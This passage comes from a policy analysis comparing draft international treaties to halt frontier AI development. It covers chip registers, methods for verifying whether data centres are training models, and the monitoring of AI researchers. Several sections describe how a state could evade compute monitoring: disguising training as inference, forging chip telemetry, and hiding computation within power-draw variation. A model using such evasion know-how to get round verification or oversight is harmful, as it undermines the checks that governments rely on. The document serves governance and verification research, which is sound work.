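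Chips are harder to recognise than weapons. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to hold a missile as it left a former missile factory. AI chips fit in a suitcase, and their appearance reveals little about what they can do. But an inspector with access to the design can tell them from phone chips, because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. MIRI leaves the methods of monitoring to an annex.

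A plant that the international body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Taiwan's position is therefore critical, because it makes most AI chips and many states do not recognise its government. MIRI models its approach on the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

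Small buyers might have trouble getting new chips. Article V lets people keep fewer than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, but Article VI requires every new AI chip to be monitored until it is installed in a declared cluster. On a strict reading, a small company with eight chips in its office could keep them but not replace them. MIRI probably means the exemption to cover new chips too, but neither article makes this clear.

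Member states can normally trade AI chips with one another, with tracking, but the international body would normally refuse sales to non-members. Chip-making machines face tighter rules because they outlast AI chips, which are typically useful for only a few years, so a country could join the treaty, build factories and then leave. The book draft therefore requires an assessment of whether the buyer might withdraw from the treaty or divert the machines. The November agreement also requires consensus on the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. This rule covers sales within a single country, so an American company would need China's consent to sell such a machine to an American factory.

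MIRI's draft also restricts ordinary advanced chips, defined as those made with a 28-nanometre process or better. Under Article VI, member states can trade these freely among themselves, but exports to other countries must be authorised and tracked. Phones and many other products contain such chips, and neither text has a rule for chips inside finished goods. If the restriction covered those chips, non-members would face something close to a general electronics embargo.

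These restrictions are meant to make membership attractive. A non-member could still use the cloud to rent chips located in a member state, and inspectors would monitor those chips, although MIRI mentions banning such rentals as a possible next step. Scher and colleagues also added a power to cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The cap would allow replacements and modest growth but prevent a country from stockpiling chips that it could use after leaving the agreement.

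### Lighter registers in the other drafts

The remaining drafts would put less on record, and some would register computation or customers instead of individual chips.

| Draft | What goes on record | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty, Miotti | Amount and location of advanced hardware | "Large concentrations", with no number |
| *A Narrow Path*, with the licences of ControlAI | Cloud providers and data centres, with their hardware and customers | 10^17 operations a second, or 50 to 100 H100s |
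| Keep the Future Human, Aguirre | Training runs above 10^25 FLOP; total computation on each custodian's hardware | Stricter checks from 10^18 operations a second, or 500 to 1,000 H100s |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Cloud customers' use of computing power; sales and purchases of hardware | No cluster size |
| Book draft, MIRI | Every chip in a covered cluster, and new AI chips from fabrication onwards | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
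| November agreement, Scher and colleagues | The same | More than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity or memory |

Miotti's treaty would oblige governments to report their own hardware to "relevant international authorities", although the agency that would check the reports does not exist yet. It defines advanced hardware as chips that can build a system above 10^21 FLOP. Nearly any data-centre chip qualifies, since by MIRI's calculation a single H100 would reach that total in 12 days. Which hardware must be reported therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a "large" concentration, and governments would have to agree on a number. The treaty sets no deadline for the first report and no rule for transfers or factories, but it requires enough detail for inspectors to verify declared sites and detect secret ones.

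The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies heavily on cloud companies, which rent computing power to many AI developers. They would have to identify their customers and report, as accurately as they can, how much computation each one uses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* draws here on a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, which is modelled on banking rules. It would have American cloud companies collect information about a customer's business, staff and intended uses, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. A regulator could then see when a developer was approaching the compute threshold, even if the developer split its work among several cloud companies, as long as they all reported to the same authority.

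Reports from cloud providers would miss developers that own their chips, as some of the largest do. The treaty partly covers these developers by requiring reports of hardware sales and purchases, which governments could compare with customs and financial records. A sales record can show that a company has 50,000 chips, but not how much training it has done with them. To measure training, the treaty would need inspections or chips that report their own activity, and such chips depend on further research.

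Aguirre proposes registering computation directly. In his example of how a halt could begin, the United States requires companies to enter training runs above 10^25 FLOP in a national database. The hardware's custodian, presumably its operator, reports the total computation performed on it. After an international agreement, custodians would send the same figures to an office in a new agency. Eventually the hardware would automatically send usage data to both the custodian and the agency, so the agency would no longer have to trust the custodian's figures. Until then, a custodian could hide a run by leaving it out of the total.

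### Which clusters could governments find?

The smallest clusters on MIRI's register are the hardest to find. MIRI and Scher et al. give rough estimates of the difficulty, and the November plan sets target dates for registering clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
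| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Outside the register | Never |

The most dangerous clusters are the easiest to find, because a site with 10,000 chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity. The mid-sized clusters in the table are more worrying, because a site with 1,000 chips could pass the limit in 12 days and MIRI does not know how hard it would be to locate. ControlAI's and Aguirre's higher minimum sizes would leave inspectors with far fewer small clusters to look for. However, an owner could keep about 50 chips without a compute licence under ControlAI's rules, and several hundred with fewer checks under Aguirre's.

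The plan's target dates also conflict with the agreement. Article V requires governments to register every cluster within 120 days, but the plan allows two years for those with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. A government that followed the plan would be in breach for about 20 months. In that time, a hidden cluster of 90 chips could complete several runs of 10^24 FLOP, each taking about 130 days. MIRI considered phasing in registration under the treaty, starting with the largest sites, but noted that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

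Scher and colleagues expect the small clusters to hold only a minority of the world's chips. They assumed that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold much of the total, and fitted it to data on AI supercomputers from Pilz and colleagues. The data may describe large clusters well, but small clusters in universities and company offices could follow a different pattern. A count based on sales records would be better evidence, and governments could start one before any treaty existed.

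Smuggled chips would be missing from many of those records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The difference of 900,000 chips is enough for nine data centres of the largest size in the table, or 9,000 clusters of 100. Some of the smuggled chips are probably in large data centres that inspectors could find easily. To find the rest, the Chinese authorities would have to trace buyers who had good reason to leave no record, and the United States would have to believe that they had succeeded.

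## How would inspectors check what chips are doing?

A register of chips shows inspectors where the hardware is, but not what it is computing. The same AI chips can run a finished model, which the drafts mostly allow, or train a new one, which they restrict. A data centre could serve a chatbot by day and train a forbidden model at night without any change to its hardware. Both of MIRI's texts therefore have an Article VII on chip-use verification, which means determining what kind of work the chips are doing. The other four drafts are much less specific.

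### How training differs from inference

During inference, chips run an input through the model to produce an answer. A training step begins the same way, but the chips then work out how each parameter should change and update it. When many chips train one model together, each usually handles its own share of the data, so they must exchange their proposed changes, called gradients, at every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that these exchanges give a large training run a regular rhythm. The chips calculate intensively, then draw less power while they communicate, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

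Inspectors can look for these differences, but a developer can reduce them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue of verification methods, assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state. Such a state could accept training 20 percent more slowly if that made the work look like inference. Some ordinary training methods also resemble inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how good they are, so the chips spend much of their time on inference.

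Checking what people use finished models for would be harder still. MIRI worries that a model could do research that helps create superintelligence. In August 2025 it thought existing models were probably not capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgement needs revisiting as models take on more research work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests running classifiers (programs that sort text automatically) over all user questions, model answers and tool use. This would reveal far more about ordinary people than checking for training, which does not require reading what they type.

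### Inspectors and cameras

Article VII of the book draft provides for continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. It lists six possible methods, and the agency's technical staff would choose which to use and update the selection.

Resident inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, check the cables and confirm that switched-off machines stayed off. They could not see what a working chip was calculating, because a server looks much the same whether it is training or running a model. If they could also read the code, they could classify the work without new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that greater access can often make up for immature technology. But the code and parameters could be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and the inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips were running that code.

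Cameras would let a few inspectors watch many chips. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras and point them at the hardware to see whether anyone added, removed or replaced chips or changed the network. Cameras reveal nothing about the computation, but they help protect the other methods, since sensors and network limits are reliable only while nobody tampers with them.

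### Power, heat and network measurements

A sensor outside the chip can measure its power use without relying on the owner's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded five-second samples of its power use as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing task. Their program distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The parameter update step in training was especially easy to recognise.

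Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. A detector that had not been trained on the disguise it was tested against caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to check for the parameter update raised that rate to at least 98 percent.

Inspectors cannot anticipate every way of disguising training, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach that Scher and Thiergart had suggested. Inspectors first record a chip's current while it does permitted work, and later treat any departure from that recording as suspicious. On one H200 chip, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the samples that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes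 of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine or screen them.

The method depends on a recording that contains no training. When Kimpson mixed training into the recording, the monitor classified training as normal, with no indication that it had failed. He recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly test the monitor on known training runs. His experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. He did not test the monitor against an owner who adapts to it.

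A meter on the power supply of a whole site would be simpler to install. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation for the same result. A site with 1,000 H100s would therefore need 23 to 44 days for training that would otherwise take 12, and inspectors would have more time to detect it. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other work with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the alarm.

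Heat measurements add little to power measurements, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, although a thermal camera could help confirm that a rack is off. Network measurements could reveal more, because training involves so much communication between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, devices that would intercept this data and compare it with the owner's declared work. Both sides would have to vet the taps, because the intercepted data could include the model itself.

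### How a slow connection can prevent training

The agency could make training impractical, rather than watch for it, by limiting how fast data move between chips. Article VII allows this, and Scher and Thiergart explain how it could work. The owner would divide a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a slow one to everything else. A pod can run a model by itself, so only questions and answers have to cross the slow connection. A training run spread over many pods would have to send its gradients over that connection repeatedly.

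For a model with 70 billion parameters, the gradients take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Exchanging them once over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes, so 100,000 training steps, with one exchange each, would take three and a half years. The same connection could carry thousands of written answers every second.

Pods need only small changes to existing network equipment, and inspectors could check them without seeing any code. However, the limit on communication might prevent some permitted uses, such as models that work with images or video. Developers could also find ways to train with less communication, which is one reason MIRI would restrict research on distributed training.

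Pods of 128 chips would also be too large for MIRI's limits. At the utilisation MIRI assumes, one pod of 128 H100s could reach the supervised level of 10^22 FLOP in less than a day and the banned level of 10^24 in about three months. Pods of 16, MIRI's limit for unregistered chips, would fit the treaty much better. The 16 chips' combined memory could still hold a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters, although smaller pods would probably be less efficient.

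The agency could also limit the chips' speed, their memory bandwidth or the number formats they use. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI usually works with 16 bits or fewer. A weather service could therefore agree to use only 64-bit numbers, which would make training AI on its chips very slow.

### Chips that report on themselves

NVIDIA's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and other readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these readings, taken once a second, to detect training with about 98 percent accuracy. Their method needed no access to code, parameters or training data, and did not slow the chips. When training was disguised, detection fell to as low as 43 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp point out a more basic weakness. The owner's software collects the readings, so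 the owner could forge them or replay old ones.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more secure design, in which a separate processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof box that could destroy the chip if anyone interfered with it. The processor could count operations, save copies of the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicates with, or stop it when a licence expired. If the design were secure enough, inspectors might not need to know where the chip was. But the United States and China would both have to be sure that nobody had built a secret weakness into the processor, which is difficult when one country's companies design it.

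### Declarations and reruns

Under Article VII, the agency may also require owners to declare what work their chips have done. The agency could check a declaration by repeating some of the declared work at its own site and comparing the results. A match would be good evidence that the work took place as described, but it would not show that the chips did nothing else.

Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a site's computing capacity to rule out other work, and MIRI's low ceiling makes this very demanding. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only 28 hours, or about 0.3 percent of a year, for a forbidden run. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of the site's capacity, the remaining 1 percent would still be enough for three forbidden runs a year.

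Power readings would still leave room for hidden computation. The energy that each operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the owner controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on NVIDIA A100 chips and found that an owner could hide extra computation equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's declared capacity without changing its total energy use. In the best case for inspectors, where they could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the share that could be hidden fell to 5.9 percent. If that figure also applied to H100s, a site with 10,000 of them could hide 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days.

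Reruns also require the owner to hand over sensitive material. To repeat the hospital consortium's diagnostic work from the earlier example, the agency would need the model and patients' scans. Scher and Thiergart would prefer to use a data centre that all sides trust, which would report only whether the results matched. The book draft places reruns at an ISIA facility. In the November agreement, the CTB only coordinates reruns, so they could perhaps take place in the owner's country.

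### Switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify

If the ISIA decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about some chips, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, considers a complete shutdown reliable even if every subtler method fails, because the power to a whole site can be cut at a single point.

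The rule could apply to many chips at first, because MIRI thinks current devices for remote monitoring probably have security flaws. Until better devices were ready, chips would need continuous on-site monitoring or would have to stay off. Keeping them off could disrupt hospitals, banks and public services, which may depend on the models running on them. Article VII does not define how much assurance is enough or set a deadline for restoring power, so a cautious agency could keep useful chips off for years. Owners would at least have a strong reason to accept inspectors and help improve the monitoring technology.

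The November agreement keeps the rule and gives the decision to the CTB. Scher and colleagues also add the possibility of remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. This would be faster than sending someone to cut the power, but a hacker or a hostile government could misuse it. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

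### Military and intelligence data centres

Both of MIRI's texts let the international body monitor sites differently, according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. An intelligence agency, for example, may have more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI and may not want any international monitoring. Its government might refuse to sign without some concession. The book draft does not specify what less intrusive monitoring would involve. The November agreement suggests more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits.

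This concession relies on the least mature methods. Inspectors can do much of the work today, but secure automated monitoring is still under development, so there might be no adequate substitute for inspectors at a military site that excluded them. Article VII's switch-off rule has no exception for sensitive sites, and on a strict reading the government would have to switch off the chips. Governments seem more likely to insist on weaker checks. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would then have a good reason to do it at a military site.

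Even external sensors could reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters. Their own probe took 10 million readings a second. The site-wide meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs only two a second and would presumably reveal much less. A defence ministry might find a slow meter and limits on the network easiest to accept, although they would not reveal small runs inside a pod.

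MIRI acknowledges that different rules for different sites could seem unfair. The risk is greater under the November agreement, because the United States and China lead the coalition and have many sensitive sites. Other members might have to admit foreign inspectors to their university computing centres while the two leading powers exempted much larger sites.

### Meters and inspectors in the other drafts

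Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies on usage reports that its hardware would eventually send automatically. The custodian would receive the same data as the agency, so it could challenge errors. The agency can enforce Aguirre's limit on total speed with a meter that doesn't distinguish training from inference. To enforce his limit on training each model, it would also have to know which operations belonged to which model. Koopmanschap and Barten find that his plan also includes bandwidth limits and a way to switch chips off remotely. All these measures depend heavily on hardware that owners cannot manipulate.

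According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* includes on-site inspectors and remote off-switches, but no cameras, external sensors or reruns. Under Miotti's 2023 treaty, the later protocol on foreign access would have to settle how to check chip use. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, testers examining the declared model would not notice a second one that the developer was secretly training on other chips.

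### Which methods are ready?

Few of the methods in Article VII would be ready if a treaty took effect soon. Scher and Thiergart expected the vast majority of the approaches in their catalogue to need years of development, and the 2026 experiments have tested only some of them.

| Method | State in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Existing technology | Governments' consent to foreign access |
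| Pods with slow connections | Proposal that needs only minor changes to existing equipment | A pod size that fits the treaty's limits |
| Standard chip readings | Available on ordinary NVIDIA chips; researchers have used them to detect training | Readings that the owner cannot forge |
| Power sensor on each chip | Prototype on a single H200 | Tests on large models and many connected chips |
| Power meter for a whole site | Simulation | Tests at a real data centre |
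| Network taps | Proposal | Suitable devices and methods of analysis |
| Reruns of declared work | Proposal | A data centre that rival states trust |
| Secure processors beside or inside chips | Research and development | Designs that rival states have vetted, then production |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and physical sensors combined with reruns. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, and could start sooner. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their study concerns thousands of chips running for months. Five thousand H100s running for three months could perform about 4×10^25 FLOP, 40 times MIRI's ceiling, so a method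 precise enough at that scale might miss a smaller run that MIRI would ban.

Scher and colleagues use a January 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that secure mechanisms on the chips would take two to five years to develop. The estimate assumes that owners would try to break the mechanisms but would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and counted the two to five years from then, which puts the first secure designs between late 2027 and late 2030.

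Evidence from 2026 supports the later dates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, places on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches at the research stage. In October, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that such methods need tamper-resistant readings and trusted monitoring software that do not yet exist. Two to five years therefore still looks like a reasonable estimate of the time remaining, assuming somebody pays for the work, but the same estimate made in 2024 was too optimistic about the earliest date.

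Owners would then have to install the new mechanisms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips could run for years with limited protection or none. Scher and colleagues think owners could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking them. They think waiting for new chips to replace the old ones might take four years. Counting from November 2025, secure monitoring of most chips would arrive between late 2028 and late 2032 with retrofitting, and between late 2031 and late 2034 without it.

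## Would AI researchers themselves be monitored?

MIRI's two texts would require monitoring some AI researchers as well as chips, because a better algorithm can make a model more capable without more computation. MIRI cites the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, as an example of how much one idea can change. It thinks more such advances are possible, because people learn from far less data than current AI models need. If research continued freely, somebody might eventually train a dangerous model within the legal limits or on a few unregistered chips. Article VIII of each text therefore restricts the research, and Article IX covers how to check that researchers comply.

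Chip monitoring would miss much of this research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper, Aaron Scher of MIRI cites a study of the new methods used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s, and MIRI would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers who want to be sure of a method eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

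### Which research would be restricted

The book draft has five categories of restricted research:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they make AI more capable or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- methods for training a model across scattered sites, or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning, in which a computer learns from data
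- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The last two categories protect the monitoring described in earlier sections. New manufacturing methods could let someone make chips outside the few factories that inspectors watch, and a data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide.

A Research Controls division within the ISIA would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to the division for review. They would have to prevent banned research. They also could not themselves fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, provide controlled tools or chips for it, or help researchers collaborate on it. The article applies this list of prohibitions to governments, so on a strict reading a private university could perhaps still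 teach a banned method. MIRI's notes suggest it wants each state to prevent such activities by anyone in its territory, for example when a company in one country hires somebody in a second to operate chips in a third.

MIRI leaves the line between controlled and banned research to the division, so nobody can yet tell how much work would have to stop. The first category is so broad that a student who found a slightly faster way to adapt a small model could be doing restricted research if the method also worked on frontier models. MIRI's definition of these methods excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as writing better prompts. But MIRI writes in its notes that the ban should cover advances in the algorithms used for inference, many of which also leave the parameters unchanged.

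The November agreement is narrower, restricting only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. A better training method is restricted if it would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed. Other approaches to AI no longer have their own category, but research on them is still restricted if it could lead to superintelligence. The agreement permits and encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The hospital consortium in the earlier example could therefore research its new technique, although the whitelist would still apply to any supervised training run.

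This narrower wording would disrupt less ordinary work, but researchers and officials would have to judge an idea's importance before anyone had tested it. Scher concedes in his 2026 paper that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. A cautious division might restrict a method just because nobody could rule out a large improvement.

### Interviews, tracking and auditors

Each government would create or choose a national agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. For instance, if a team working on drug discovery found a much better general training method, it could report the method without publishing it.

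International monitoring would be in addition to this. Article IX lists three measures aimed at researchers and their employers, all of which remain in some form in the November agreement.

| Measure | Book draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas | By the ISIA | By the United States and China, perhaps with the researcher's own government overseeing |
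| Tracking of the same people | Employment and whereabouts | Employment only |
| Auditors inside high-risk organisations | From the ISIA | From the United States and China |

Both texts present these measures as examples, so the Research Controls division could leave some out or add others. The removal of "whereabouts" is the most important change for the people being monitored. The book draft does not define the term, which could mean anything from reporting a change of address to continuous location tracking.

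Neither version of Article IX limits how long researchers can be tracked. Someone who worked on training methods in 2019 and then became a schoolteacher would still have "previously worked" on a restricted topic, and the halt could last for decades. The article also doesn't specify whether researchers may refuse an interview or bring a lawyer.

The switch to American and Chinese interviewers also means that each country's officials could question engineers from the other's AI companies. The interviews might expose trade secrets or give intelligence services a chance to recruit. Oversight by the researcher's own government would make both harder, but a researcher would be unlikely to reveal a secret government project in front of that government's officials.

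The auditors would work in organisations whose permitted projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, and in some that used to do AI research. As Scher interprets the November agreement, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep running their existing models but would have to give up frontier research and accept monitoring. MIRI compares the auditors to the US energy department's field offices inside nuclear laboratories. Scher compares them to the full-time inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at nuclear power plants since 1978. AI auditors would have to recognise forbidden ideas in code or notes, however, whereas reactor inspectors mostly deal with equipment and procedures.

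MIRI leaves penalties to each government, as long as they deter people. The book draft's notes say that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the death penalty for disclosing nuclear data with treasonous intent. The notes to the November agreement mention only fines and imprisonment under that act and say it may not apply directly. Both sets of notes suggest that states could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

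### How many people would be watched?

MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The November agreement bases this figure on the 2,708 contributors named in six companies' papers and announcements for recent models, rounded up to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, may be critical to frontier development. David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

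About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. That figure may be closer to the number of people Article IX would affect, because the article covers former researchers and people in adjacent areas, including academics. Some attendees are probably students or recruiters who would be of little interest to inspectors. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier development.

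If inspectors interviewed everyone once a year, they would need to conduct about 20 interviews per working day for 5,000 people, or about 280 for 70,000. The smaller programme seems manageable for an international agency, but the larger one would probably need automated checks or a way to select people at higher risk.

Monitoring chip researchers could add many more people. The November notes estimate that the most relevant hardware companies have about a million employees, although perhaps only a few thousand are crucial researchers. MIRI suggests monitoring these companies rather than their staff, since a small group could hardly build its own chip factory. That reasoning doesn't apply to algorithms, because a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without being on any list of top researchers. The notes put the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge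 of AI in the millions or tens of millions.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is the most detailed study of how a research ban could be verified. Scher describes 28 mechanisms: eight for finding or deterring secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for known chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He chose them from a larger set and ranked them informally by cost and benefit.

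Several monitoring measures could begin quickly, including interviews, ordinary intelligence work and whistleblower channels. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that interviews were likely to be effective. High-risk organisations could also require at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no restricted research was under way, much as American company executives must certify their financial reports. Signed statements cost little, but Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent cheat.

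Other mechanisms go well beyond Article IX. Researchers might have to use work computers with monitoring software, or work in secure rooms without their own phones. They might have to register controlled projects in advance and submit the results for review before publication. Undercover officers could pretend to recruit for an illegal project to see who accepted. Scher also includes lie detectors, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation, but an unreliable test given to tens of thousands of people could cast suspicion on many who had done nothing wrong.

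For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all the code and show human inspectors only suspected violations, which could protect trade secrets and privacy. But inspectors would need to know that the organisation had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the system into approving a forbidden method.

AI systems may eventually do most AI research, which would make monitoring people less important. Governments could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees would raise. However, a copy of a model is much harder to find than a human researcher, particularly if it runs on consumer hardware. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because they could both run such models and test the results.

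The law would also discourage research before inspectors caught anyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. Even if the figure is right, the remaining researchers could be those most determined to hide their work.

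Scher does not try to decide which research should be illegal, and he is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban. Checking for a few clearly described training methods would be much simpler than checking for anything that might contribute to superintelligence, so his feasibility estimate cannot show whether the categories in MIRI's texts are enforceable.

### How the other four drafts treat research

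*A Narrow Path* focuses on what AI systems can do. Its prohibition on AI that improves other AI would stop companies from automating their research, which might be one of the fastest ways to improve their algorithms. But the rule would not seem to cover a person who thought of a better algorithm and programmed it without AI. ControlAI's proposed national ban on deliberately developing superintelligence would apply to people more directly, because it depends on their intentions. Prosecutors might need a researcher's messages or testimony to prove the offence. They would normally seek this evidence after a suspicion arose, whereas MIRI's measures would apply even to researchers whom nobody suspected.

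Aguirre's Keep the Future Human relies on the agency's power to lower the compute limits. Researchers could keep publishing, but every developer might be allowed less computing power as a result. MIRI does not rely on this power alone, because limits low enough to offset years of progress would eventually apply to clusters that inspectors could not find.

Governance audits under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty could bring auditors into contact with individual employees, but only to assess how a company manages risk. The treaty's sponsor, the Existential Risk Observatory, separately proposed a ban on frontier capabilities research in its *AI Policy Proposals* (2023). Miotti's 2023 treaty does not yet have an international agency that could interview researchers.

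### Free speech and academic freedom

A ban on publishing research would face a serious challenge in American courts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified research and then stopped someone from publishing it, courts would treat this as a "prior restraint", meaning censorship before publication, and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

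The Supreme Court applied this test in 1971, when it rejected the government's attempt to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study. In 1979, at the government's request, a district court blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

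AI research would be harder to suppress under the same test, because judges in the *Progressive* case already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI in 2025, and no clear precedent for blocking publication over a speculative risk, even a risk to everyone's survival. They advise lawmakers to write the justification into the law. That might help, but a judge would still want evidence about the particular paper the government wanted to suppress. Many restricted papers would contain only a small efficiency improvement, and the danger would come from hundreds of such improvements combined.

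Mark and Scher think licences for releasing models would be easier to defend. A licensing scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and a right for applicants to go to court, and the government must justify any refusal. Governments could try to design the review of controlled research to meet the same requirements. MIRI's texts let researchers ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change a boundary, but Article VIII does not provide for an appeal to a court. The division could also revise the categories as conditions change, which would make it difficult to keep the standards clear.

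MIRI acknowledges that the constitutional question is unresolved. It suggests that governments could start with the funding and publication of research, since most researchers want to keep respectable jobs and obey the law. Cutting off public funding would probably cause fewer legal problems than forbidding publication. A treaty does not exempt the American government from the First Amendment, so the United States could breach the treaty because a judge allowed someone to publish. The Chinese government would be much less likely to lose such a case.

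Governments could also use the ban against their critics. An official who wanted to silence a computer scientist could claim that the scientist's work was close to a restricted topic, then demand interviews and records. Scher warns that some of his mechanisms could aid political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He proposes automating checks where possible and designing the others very carefully, but leaves the safeguards to future work. MIRI's texts require sensitive information in the inspectors' reports to be kept as confidential as possible, which protects researchers against leaks more than against their own government.

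### How well do the precedents fit?

MIRI's main precedent is the American system for nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company, unless the government releases it. Under MIRI's research restrictions, private researchers could likewise produce forbidden knowledge by accident, and officials would have to keep deciding what to forbid. Congress relaxed the nuclear system in 1954 so that companies could receive some of the information for civilian nuclear power, somewhat as MIRI would allow controlled research under supervision.

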